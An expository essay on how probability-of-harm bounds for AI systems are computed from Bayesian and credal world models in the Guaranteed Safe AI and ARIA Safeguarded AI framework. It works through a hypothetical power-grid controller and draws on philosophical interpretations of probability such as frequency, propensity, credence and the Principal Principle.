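# What a Probability-of-Harm Bound Means When It Comes from a Bayesian or Credal World Model

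## How a world model produces a probability of harm

A probability-of-harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that a machine will cause some specified harm, for example "less than one in a million per year of operation". Engineers and regulators have long used such limits for nuclear plants and aircraft. Some researchers want them for AI systems that run important or dangerous equipment. The worst accidents are too rare to count and too harmful to wait for, so these researchers would calculate the bound using a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect the world that can be used to work out the probabilities of outcomes.

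The meaning of a probability of harm depends on how the model represents ignorance. A Bayesian model assigns a weight to each of several competing hypotheses about the world, while a credal model keeps many possible sets of weights without choosing among them. Given the same evidence, the two can produce probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and a safety limit may well fall between them.

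### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in its most general form. The paper calls an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and argues that testing alone cannot supply one because testers may fail to find the serious failures. It cites civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

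The guarantee needs three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and "harm" from here on means that the system violates it. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, inside the world model, and returns a result that outsiders can audit.

One example is a controller for a regional power grid, which decides minute by minute which generators to run and how much current each line carries. (All figures in this example are hypothetical.) Its specification might prohibit commands that cause a regional blackout and cap the probability of one at $10^{-6}$ per year. Whether a command causes a blackout depends on things outside the controller, so the world model has to cover lines, generators, weather, demand and the people in the control room. Without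 a world model, a verifier could check only relations between the controller's inputs and outputs, such as whether it ever orders a current above a line's rating.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues make this precise. Let $S$ be the states of the world, $A$ the actions open to the system and $O$ the observations it can receive. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

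which takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the system observes and what state comes next. If the set always has one member, $m$ is an ordinary probabilistic model. The main text also allows a distribution over several world models. So the framework admits a single model, a weighted collection of models, or a set with no weights, and it leaves the choice to whoever builds the system.

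The specification assigns one value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range, say from 0 to $10^{-6}$. The model may return many probabilities of harm, while the specification returns one number, so whoever writes the specification has to choose a rule for reducing them to one. Taking the highest is an obvious rule, but there are others.

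The framework has since gained some standing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities. That category includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability rather than with certainty. The paper also acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct.

### Which results count as a guarantee

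Under this definition, a verifier may prove that the system always obeys the specification, or it may prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where no proof is available, it may estimate such a bound by a method that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, where there is no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly rigorous tests, and levels 4 and 5 are automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At level 6 the verifier uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input given unlimited time, and level 7 adds a search focused on the inputs where failure seems most likely. A level 8 verifier also reports, after a finite run, how much it has left uncovered. At level 9 the verifier returns a *sound bound*, a number that the true probability of failure does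 not exceed. A proof that failure is impossible also counts as level 9, with a bound of zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

They think strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof of any length, and people need to understand only that code.

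The definition is looser than the scale because it accepts "asymptotic" guarantees, which levels 6 and 7 provide. An asymptotic guarantee does not limit the error in the estimate when the computation stops. A level 6 estimate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand, whereas a level 9 bound cannot be below the probability of harm under the world model.

A sound bound on the probability of a blackout is a theorem about the model, which may differ from the actual grid. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this difference with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a grid model that advances hour by hour, a year has 8,760 steps. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the formula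 gives about 0.9913, so the probability of a violation could be nearly 0.9% a year even though the verifier has proved harm impossible in the model. To reduce the allowance for model error to one in a million per year, $\epsilon$ would have to be around $10^{-10}$ per hour.

Few people could defend a figure like that for a power grid. The alternative is to include uncertainty about the model in the model itself, so that the computed probability of harm accounts for it.

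### Weights on hypotheses

A *hypothesis* is one candidate world model, with its own probability of harm. (Dalrymple and colleagues say "theory", hence the letter $T$ below.) Suppose the grid controller's engineers have three:

| Hypothesis | What it supposes about the grid | Harm rate (per year) | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faults strike independently, as in past records | $10^{-8}$ | 0.9 |
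| B | Heat and storms bring faults in clusters | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0999 |
| C | The controller's own commands can start a cascade of failures | $10^{-3}$ | 0.0001 |

The *harm rate* is the probability of harm per year of operation if that hypothesis is true. The weights come from Bayes' rule. Before looking at the data $D$, the engineers give each hypothesis a *prior* weight $P(T)$. Each hypothesis also implies a probability $P(D \mid T)$ for the data they then observe. The *posterior* weight is

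$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}.$$

The numerator is larger the more plausible a hypothesis was beforehand and the better it predicted the data. The denominator, a sum over all the hypotheses, makes the weights add up to 1. Many combinations of prior and data lead to the weights in the table. For instance, if the engineers gave each hypothesis a prior probability of one third, the data must have been 9,000 times as probable under A as under C, and about nine times as probable under A as under B.

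To get a single probability of harm $H$, one averages the harm rates by posterior weight:

$$P(H \mid D) = \sum_T P(H \mid T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

This is the *predictive probability*. It combines weights, which usually express degrees of belief, with harm rates, which can look more like physical properties of the grid.

Three hypotheses fit in a table, but a realistic model would have an enormous number, and exact Bayesian calculation over them is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues expect approximations to be used instead. One trains a neural network to draw hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior weights. Another, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate models and reweights it as data arrive. Both get closer to the true posterior with more computation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and argues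 for combining learning with verification. Agents would refine a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version of it for the verifier, and the paper cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces.

### Possibilities without weights

Some unknowns are hard to handle this way. An operator who sees an alarm may immediately cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, wait, or override the controller. The engineers might have no basis for saying how likely each reaction is, and a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would be extremely hard to build.

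Dalrymple and colleagues suggest *nondeterminism* for such cases, a term from the theory of computation that does not mean randomness. The model lists the behaviours it allows without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification for every one. If waiting leads to a harm probability of $10^{-7}$ and overriding leads to $10^{-5}$, the system has to be acceptable at $10^{-5}$. Economists and philosophers call this sort of ignorance *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. *Position* (2025), a paper on how AI should handle ignorance, illustrates it with roulette. A player at one wheel cannot foresee the next spin but knows how often each number comes up in the long run, whereas a player who must pick among several wheels of unknown construction does not know which odds apply.

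If a Bayesian model gives equal weight to each of an operator's possible reactions, the probabilities depend on how the reactions are listed. If waiting is one of three reactions, it gets a probability of one third. If it is split into "waits one minute" and "waits ten minutes", the two together get one half, although nobody has learned anything about operators. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) makes the general point that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure and no natural standard for calling a distribution uniform.

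In a nondeterministic model, adding a behaviour to the list can raise the worst-case probability of harm but never lower it, so a cautious modeller who keeps adding behaviours may end up with a bound too high to be useful.

### Credal sets and upper probability

A model of the grid will probably need weights for some unknowns and bare lists for others. A *credal set* accommodates both. It is a set $K$ of probability distributions, all of which stay in play because the evidence does not single one out. The *upper probability* of harm is the highest that any of them gives, and the *lower probability* is the lowest:

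$$\overline{P}(H) = \sup_{P \in K} P(H), \qquad \underline{P}(H) = \inf_{P \in K} P(H).$$

Suppose the members of $K$ are different weightings of the same hypotheses, and $r_T$ is the harm rate under hypothesis $T$. The upper probability is then the supremum (sup) of $\sum_T p_T\, r_T$ over all the weightings $p$ in $K$, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists.

Most definitions also require the set to be convex, meaning that any blend of two members is itself a member. This requirement doesn't affect a harm bound, because a blend of two distributions gives a probability of harm between theirs and so never changes the maximum. Two extreme cases show how credal sets relate to the earlier approaches. If $K$ contains one distribution, the upper probability is the Bayesian predictive probability. If $K$ contains every weighting of A, B and C, the maximum comes from putting all the weight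 on C, and the result is the same as treating the three hypotheses as a bare list.

### How ARIA's programme uses both

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme built on these ideas. In the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another system's actions and lets it act only within agreed limits. He wanted one mathematical framework to cover both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The thesis's sample specification caps the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Under that definition, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count as harm by the grid controller.

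ARIA's first call for proposals on theory, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of the two kinds of uncertainty. It defined a correct result as one in which, for every model in the class under consideration, the probability of harm from deployment stays below a limit that society has set. This is a condition on the upper probability, so good models in the class cannot offset a bad one. The result therefore depends heavily on what the engineers enter as "a model". If they enter A, B and C separately, C alone determines whether the condition is met, but if they first blend the three into one weighted model, C has little effect.

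The programme's aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to have a dedicated machine-learning team develop. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, confirmed in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million meant for that team would go to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Another aim in the first thesis was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann judged timely international agreement on this less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

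After the change, Ammann still wants a framework for "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", still gives an upper bound on the probability of harm as an example of a specification, and lists grid balancing among the uses that require quantitative assurance. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the theory teams' task as finding new ways to represent "different sources of uncertainty". But Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She prefers to use a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the desired property.

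Demonstrations on physical systems are now further off. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, the most natural place for a grid controller with a computed harm probability. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models. Such proofs usually show that a property holds if the assumptions do, without giving a probability. The programme may therefore deliver a lot of verified software before it delivers a harm bound of the kind its theory describes.

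### Four figures for one grid controller

Suppose the grid's regulator has set a limit of $10^{-6}$ per year, and the engineers want to know whether their controller meets it.

They can start with the predictive probability:

$$0.9 \times 10^{-8} + 0.0999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.0001 \times 10^{-3} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-7}.$$

That is about a fifth of the limit. Hypothesis C supplies almost half of it, despite a weight of one in ten thousand, so the figure is hard to approximate. A program that estimated the posterior by drawing 1,000 hypotheses at random from it would miss C about nine times in ten and give roughly $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$. If it drew C once, it would give roughly $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which would put the controller over the limit.

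The engineers could instead bound the unknown harm rate itself. The rate is at most $10^{-6}$ under hypotheses A and B, which have a combined weight of 0.9999. So the rate is at most $10^{-6}$ with posterior probability 0.9999. This is a *credible bound*, and at that probability the controller meets the limit exactly.

Now suppose some of the engineers doubt the weight on C. The evidence, they say, shows only that it lies somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.01. They agree about B, so any extra weight for C must come from A. Writing $w$ for the weight of C, the credal set consists of the weightings $(0.9001 - w,\ 0.0999,\ w)$, and the probability of harm rises with $w$. The upper probability is therefore the value at $w = 0.01$:

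$$0.8901 \times 10^{-8} + 0.0999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The controller now exceeds the limit tenfold. The lower probability is still $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, the figure the engineers started with.

Finally, they could leave the hypotheses unweighted and require the controller to be safe under each one. The bound is then the harm rate under the worst hypothesis, C, which is $10^{-3}$.

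| What the engineers report | Value | Limit of $10^{-6}$ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | Met |
| Credible bound, with probability 0.9999 | $10^{-6}$ | Met |
| Upper probability, C's weight between 0.0001 and 0.01 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Exceeded 10 times |
| Worst single hypothesis | $10^{-3}$ | Exceeded 1,000 times |

The controller would run under two of the figures and stay off under two, even though all of them are calculated from the same three hypotheses and harm rates.

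## Frequency, propensity and degree of belief

The regulator's limit of $10^{-6}$ per year could be a claim about how often blackouts happen, about a physical tendency of the grid, or about how strongly somebody should expect a blackout. Philosophers have defended all three as the meaning of probability. A world model's arithmetic is the same under each, but different facts would make the result true, and on some readings no such fact exists.

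Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a utility runs 10,000 similar controllers, each managing a local network. In the second, a single controller takes over a large grid, and nobody has run a controller like it before.

### Frequency in a reference class

The Victorian logician John Venn identified an event's probability with the proportion of cases in some class, called the *reference class*, in which the event happened. For the controllers, a case is a system-year, one system operating for one year.

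In a class of $n$ cases, any frequency must be a multiple of $1/n$, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out. The fleet supplies 10,000 system-years in one year, so its blackout frequency for that year can be zero, one in 10,000, two in 10,000 and so on, but not one in a million. The fleet would have to run for a century with only one blackout to have that frequency. The new controller's first year is a single case, so its blackout frequency can only be 0 or 1.

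Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach avoided this graininess by defining probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials. Reichenbach required only that the limit exist. Von Mises also required it to stay the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier outcomes, and he called a sequence that meets both requirements a *collective*. The second requirement excludes sequences with patterns that a gambler could exploit, and it would also exclude some grids' blackout records. If hot summers come in runs, the years just after a blackout will have more blackouts than average, so the record is not a collective.

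"One in a million per year" then means that if the system-years continued forever, the proportion with a blackout would settle at one in a million. No real fleet runs forever, and any finite record is compatible with any limiting proportion. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), objected that no single infinite sequence is the one that would result if a trial went on repeating, because countless sequences might result, with different frequencies.

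Von Mises accepted that single cases have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, a harm bound for the new controller would be equally meaningless. Strictly, a bound for the fleet would be too, because 10,000 machines is still a finite number. Engineers usually treat a large fleet as a close enough approximation, but at these rates it is not a very close one, because a fleet whose harm rate was exactly at the limit would expect only one blackout a century.

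### Propensity

Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements about single events, such as the claim that a particular radium atom has a 50% probability of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a disposition of a repeatable experimental arrangement to produce outcomes with a certain limiting frequency. An arrangement can have a disposition it never displays, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The new controller could therefore have a probability of harm even if it ran for only a year. The disposition would belong to the whole arrangement, including the lines, the weather and the people in the control room.

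In *Varieties of propensity* (2000), Donald Gillies defends a theory that drops the infinite sequence. In his theory, propensities belong to repeatable conditions and tend to produce frequencies *approximately* equal to the probabilities over a long series of repetitions. He contrasts this long-run theory with single-case theories, in which a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Ronald Giere held a single-case theory, as did Popper in later life.

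Gillies and Giere interpret the same probability differently. Suppose the grid's probability of a blackout this year is exactly at the regulator's limit of one in a million. For Gillies, this means the grid has a very strong tendency to produce blackouts at a frequency of about one per million repetitions of the year. For Giere, one in a million is the strength of the grid's tendency to black out this year, which is very weak.

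The fleet suits Gillies's theory because the utility repeats the conditions. The new controller's deployment is unprecedented, so it fits more naturally into a single-case theory. But Gillies objects that nobody can test statements about single-case propensities, and he calls them "metaphysical rather than scientific".

In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, Suárez (2014) in turn criticizes Gillies's own theory for identifying propensities with objective probabilities. Paul Humphreys's 1985 argument gives one reason to doubt that identification. Bayes' rule can reverse conditional probabilities, but causal tendencies run in only one direction. For example, a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient.

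A Bayesian world model depends on this reversal to get from $P(D \mid T)$ to the posterior weight $P(T \mid D)$. A grid of the kind hypothesis C describes may well have a propensity to produce certain fault records, but the records have no propensity to make the grid behave as C describes, so the posterior weights are not propensities.

### Degree of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took probability to be a person's degree of belief, which they measured by bets. In de Finetti's definition, your probability for an event is the rate $p$ at which you would swap a certain sum $pS$ for a sum $S$ that you receive only if the event happens, whichever side of the exchange you are on. Someone whose probability of a blackout this year is one in a million would regard £1 as the fair price, to buy or to sell, of a ticket that pays £1 million if the blackout happens. (Some people have one price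 for buying and another for selling, and betting accounts of upper probability begin there.)

This reading applies easily to the new controller, since a bet needs no repetition. Tiny probabilities are harder to measure by betting, though. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, because a large sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one. But with a £100 prize, the fair price of the blackout ticket is a hundredth of a penny, and Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with trifles. The event can also make the prize worthless, as with a bet placed by a man in Britain during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

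A more serious worry is that the theory places so few constraints on a person's beliefs. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that if your betting prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets on which you lose whatever happens. Bayesians of de Finetti's kind therefore require only that people obey those rules and update on evidence by conditioning. An engineer could begin with a weight of one half on hypothesis C, or one in a trillion, and meet the standard either way.

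Ramsey thought that reasonable belief needed more than this. If someone habitually infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, he said, their best degree of belief is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. Engineers can get such a proportion from the fleet's record, at least over a long enough period. The new controller has no record of its own, so its engineers have to use one from similar systems.

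### Choosing the reference class

Suppose the new controller will run the latest software in a region with hot summers, and the utility has these (hypothetical) records for older machines:

| Older controllers | Blackouts | System-years | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 400,000 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| In regions with hot summers | 6 | 100,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| With the latest software | 1 | 100,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
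| With both | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

The engineers could count the new controller with any of these groups, and the probability they get depends on which they pick. This is the *reference class problem*. Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest of these groups has no blackouts in 5,000 system-years, which is too few years to reliably estimate a rate near one in a million. Even narrower classes exist, down to the one whose only member is the new controller.

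Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that propensity and subjectivist theories have versions of the reference class problem, which is often treated as a problem for frequency theories alone. Both versions would arise for the controller. A long-run propensity belongs to repeatable conditions, so somebody has to say whether "the same conditions" include the same software or the same climate. A subjectivist who follows Ramsey and wants beliefs to match frequencies has to say which frequencies.

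De Finetti's followers avoid the problem, since they never required the match. Hájek replies that theories which avoid the problem do so by leaving out too much, so that it is unclear why probability should guide action at all. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point against a proposal to treat probabilities about individuals as degrees of belief instead of propensities. The paper argues that changing the interpretation doesn't help, because the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain the beliefs.

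*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently, although those tools cannot solve it for an individual case. In an ideal reference class, no way of subdividing the members would change the probability. The paper notes that nobody can verify this with finite data and computation, because the condition covers every possible subdivision. The fleet's operator can at least check the subdivisions that seem to matter, such as hot regions or old transformers, but the operator of the new controller has no group of cases to subdivide.

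Another approach is to use causes to choose the reference class. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by restating propensities in terms of Judea Pearl's causal models. A world model is similar in that each hypothesis determines which features are relevant. Hot summers make no difference under hypothesis A but a large one under B. But the engineers don't know which hypothesis is true, so their doubt about the reference class becomes doubt about the hypotheses, and they still need weights for those.

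### Chances inside hypotheses, credence across them

Lewis thought science needs two concepts of probability. *Chance* is objective. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year whatever anyone believes about it, and whether or not there are other atoms like it. *Credence* is reasonable degree of belief.

The predictive probability of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ combines chances and credences. The harm rates are naturally read as chances. If C is true, for example, the grid has a one in a thousand chance of a blackout this year. The weights are credences. Faults on this grid either occur independently or they don't, so the 0.9 on hypothesis A does not describe the grid. Reading it as a frequency would require a population of grids in which A is true of nine tenths.

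To combine the two, one needs a rule that connects them. Lewis called his the *Principal Principle*. Let $\mathrm{Cr}$ be any reasonable initial credence function, and let $E$ be admissible evidence, a term explained below. Then

$$\mathrm{Cr}(H \mid \text{the chance of } H \text{ is } x,\ E) = x.$$

If you are certain that the chance of a blackout is one in a thousand, your degree of belief that one will happen should also be one in a thousand.

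Lewis supported the principle with questions about a coin. He answered that if you are sure the coin is fair, you should believe to degree 50% that the next toss will land heads, even if the coin is visibly lopsided and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. This evidence bears on the outcome only through the chance, and you have already made up your mind about the chance. If a reliable witness then tells you that the coin has landed heads, your degree of belief should be close to 100%. The witness's report bears directly on the outcome, so it is *inadmissible* and the principle doesn't apply. For a chance assessed on 1 January, the grid's past fault records are admissible, but an alarm in July showing that lines have begun to trip is not.

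Chances also change with time. In another of Lewis's examples, a person entering a labyrinth at 11:00 has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. Some bad turns lower the chance to 26% by 11:30, and some good ones then raise it to 78% by 11:45. A figure "per year" normally refers to the chance at the start of the year, so a heat wave can later push the chance of a blackout well above the certified value without anyone having made a mistake.

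Lewis's last question has the same structure as the engineers' calculation. You give 27% of your belief to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should be

$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

None of the three hypotheses gives heads a chance of 62%, and likewise none of the engineers' hypotheses gives the grid a harm rate of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$. If the utility ran a fleet of these controllers for long enough, and the same hypothesis held for all of them, the blackout frequency would approach $10^{-8}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-3}$ per system-year, depending on which hypothesis was true. Presenting the predictive probability as a forecast of the fleet's accident rate therefore confuses a credence with a chance.

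The principle is widely used but open to dispute. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that when chances inform degrees of belief, subjective Bayesianism conflicts with ordinary standards of what is reasonable. They trace the problem to a tension between the Principal Principle and the assumption that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities. The averaging in a Bayesian world model relies on both.

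### What a "true probability" of harm could be

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a sound bound as a value that "the true probability of something happening" does not exceed. If probabilities are limiting frequencies, the true probability is the limit in some endless sequence, and a new controller considered on its own has no such limit. If they are propensities, the true probability is a fact about the grid, and the bound may be wrong about it even when the proof is flawless, because the proof concerns the model. For a follower of de Finetti, there is no true probability for opinions to be right or wrong about. The nearest thing is the outcome, which one could score as 1 if the blackout happens and 0 if it doesn't.

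The "true" probability could also be, more modestly, the exact value that the model implies, rather than the estimate that a program returns. This interpretation works on every reading of probability. Dalrymple and colleagues support it when they describe a proof of zero failure probability as holding "relative to the world model". In this sense the engineers' weighted model has a true probability of harm, about $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, and a program that missed hypothesis C and returned $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ as an upper bound would be unsound. Soundness then protects the regulator against errors in computing the number, but not against errors in the weights or the hypotheses.

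The stronger, physical sense of "true" is hard to apply if the world is deterministic. Lewis held that determinism leaves no room for chances strictly between 0 and 1. On that view, if the weather, the equipment and the operators all follow deterministic laws, the chance of a blackout this year is either 0 or 1. A bound of one in a million is then correct only if there will be no blackout, which is a much stronger claim than anyone meant to certify.

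Other philosophers make room for chance in a deterministic world. Barry Loewer allows the laws to include a probability distribution over initial conditions. This works in physics, where statistical mechanics follows from Newton's laws, such a distribution, and the assumption that the distant past had low entropy. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* also defines the chance of a particular event in terms of a more general kind of probability. In *Some Further Remarks on Propensity*, Patrick Suppes found quite different sorts of propensity even within classical mechanics and doubted that any deep theory would unify them.

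Loewer's approach suits a grid simulation, in which the circuit equations are fixed and the starting weather and demand vary, but someone has to choose the distribution for the starting conditions. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. They would infer these facts from data, allowing for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. So even a model built on exact physical laws needs some credences to produce a probability of harm.

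### Whose belief?

A credence is normally a person's degree of belief, but a computer calculates the posterior. Engineers can look at a posterior over three hypotheses and decide whether they believe it, but nobody holds a posterior over millions of hypotheses as an opinion.

The posterior might be read as the machine's own degree of belief. Lewis took an agent's credences to be the probabilities that, paired with suitable utilities, make best sense of how the agent is disposed to behave. On this account, the computed probability of harm might count as a controller's belief if the controller shuts itself down whenever that probability exceeds $10^{-6}$. The case is much weaker for a verifier that only prints the number. The posterior is most safely described as the degree of belief a person would have if they started from this prior, accepted these hypotheses and updated on the data without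 error.

The regulator may not be that person. Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition hold that she doesn't have to be, since she can be coherent with another prior. Objective Bayesians hold that evidence largely determines what it is rational to believe, and the most extreme of them hold that any body of evidence makes only one set of degrees of belief rational. If they are right and the engineers found the right prior, everyone who has the evidence should adopt the computed posterior. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's *evidential probability* also begins from an initial distribution, which measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, but he declines to give a procedure for finding it.

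There is a less demanding route. People who know little about the weather adopt a forecaster's 10% chance of rain as their own. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with credences $P$ who treats $pr$ as an expert satisfies

$$P(H \mid pr(H) = x) = x.$$

Deference to an expert has the same form as the Principal Principle, with the expert's opinion in place of chance. Bas van Fraassen's version restricts the deference to a particular family of propositions, which would be useful here. A regulator could defer to the model about the load on a line but not about whether an operator will override the controller. She would want a reason to defer, such as a good record of predictions. Unlike a fleet, which can build up such a record, the new controller starts without one, but the model's predictions of smaller, more common faults might partly make up for that.

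The space shuttle program shows why a probability shouldn't be taken on trust. After *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA's management told the official inquiry that it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Anyone who mistook the managers' target for an expectation like the engineers' would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts the case and observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and extracted from experts' qualitative judgements. The prior weight on a hypothesis like C, which concerns a kind of failure nobody has seen, would have to come from such judgements.

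### The chance that the argument is wrong

A regulator who accepts the prior, the hypotheses and the data still has a reason not to adopt the result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe $X$ has really calculated its probability *given that the argument is sound*. If $A$ stands for the argument's being sound (and no longer for the first hypothesis), the probability that matters is

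$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks it has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$ to the reader's probability of catastrophe. The total should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

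Adding the same guesses to the grid controller's predictive probability of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ gives about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is over the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues' allowance for model error, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, is stricter still, because it includes no chance of safety once the model has gone wrong, which amounts to setting $P(X \mid \neg A)$ to 1.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. That range is only a loose guide to the reliability of a safety case, but it doesn't suggest that one in a thousand is too pessimistic a guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. They also divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof deals with most calculation errors but does little about errors in the theory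 or model, which can be large. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise the risk estimate when the reported figure is extremely low, because practically any value of $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is higher. A downward correction to a one in a billion estimate can remove at most one in a billion, while an upward correction can add thousands of times as much. They accept that for probabilities in general, such doubt only adds uncertainty, since the true value could as easily be lower than the reported one as higher.

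Their own main example shows that correcting an argument sometimes lowers the estimated risk. An influential analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect. Nobody could have observed a universe in which such a disaster had already destroyed their planet. Their repaired argument put the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ per year. This doesn't undermine the reply, because before the repair nobody knew whether fixing the flaw would raise or lower the bound.

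The reply becomes weaker as the computed figure rises. If the engineers reported the upper probability of $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, the same allowance for a flawed argument would increase it by only a tenth. This problem therefore affects cautious bounds less than optimistic ones.

The engineers could try to build the allowance into the model by adding a fourth hypothesis, "something else", with its own weight and harm rate. That would help, but the enlarged model is still an argument that might be mistaken, and Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed. A person outside the model has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong and how bad things would be if it were. Until someone does, the computed probability of harm is conditional on the model and does not represent anyone's full degree of belief.

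## The average risk and the limit on an unknown harm rate

"Harm below one in a million per year" could be a forecast for next year or a limit on the harm rate. As a forecast, it means that the probability of harm next year, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most $10^{-6}$. As a limit, it means that the engineers are sure to some stated degree, often 95%, that the unknown harm rate is at most $10^{-6}$. The grid controller met both conditions, but a system can meet one and fail the other badly.

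Let $R$ be the unknown harm rate, which equals $r_T$ if hypothesis $T$ is true. The forecast concerns the predictive probability, which is the posterior mean of $R$:

$$P(H \mid D) = E[R \mid D] \le 10^{-6}.$$

The limit is a credible bound:

$$P(R \le 10^{-6} \mid D) = \sum_{T:\; r_T \le 10^{-6}} P(T \mid D) \ge 0.95.$$

Each hypothesis contributes to the average risk in proportion to its harm rate. The credible bound depends only on the total weight of the hypotheses whose harm rates are within the limit, so it doesn't matter whether the others exceed the limit slightly or by a factor of a thousand.

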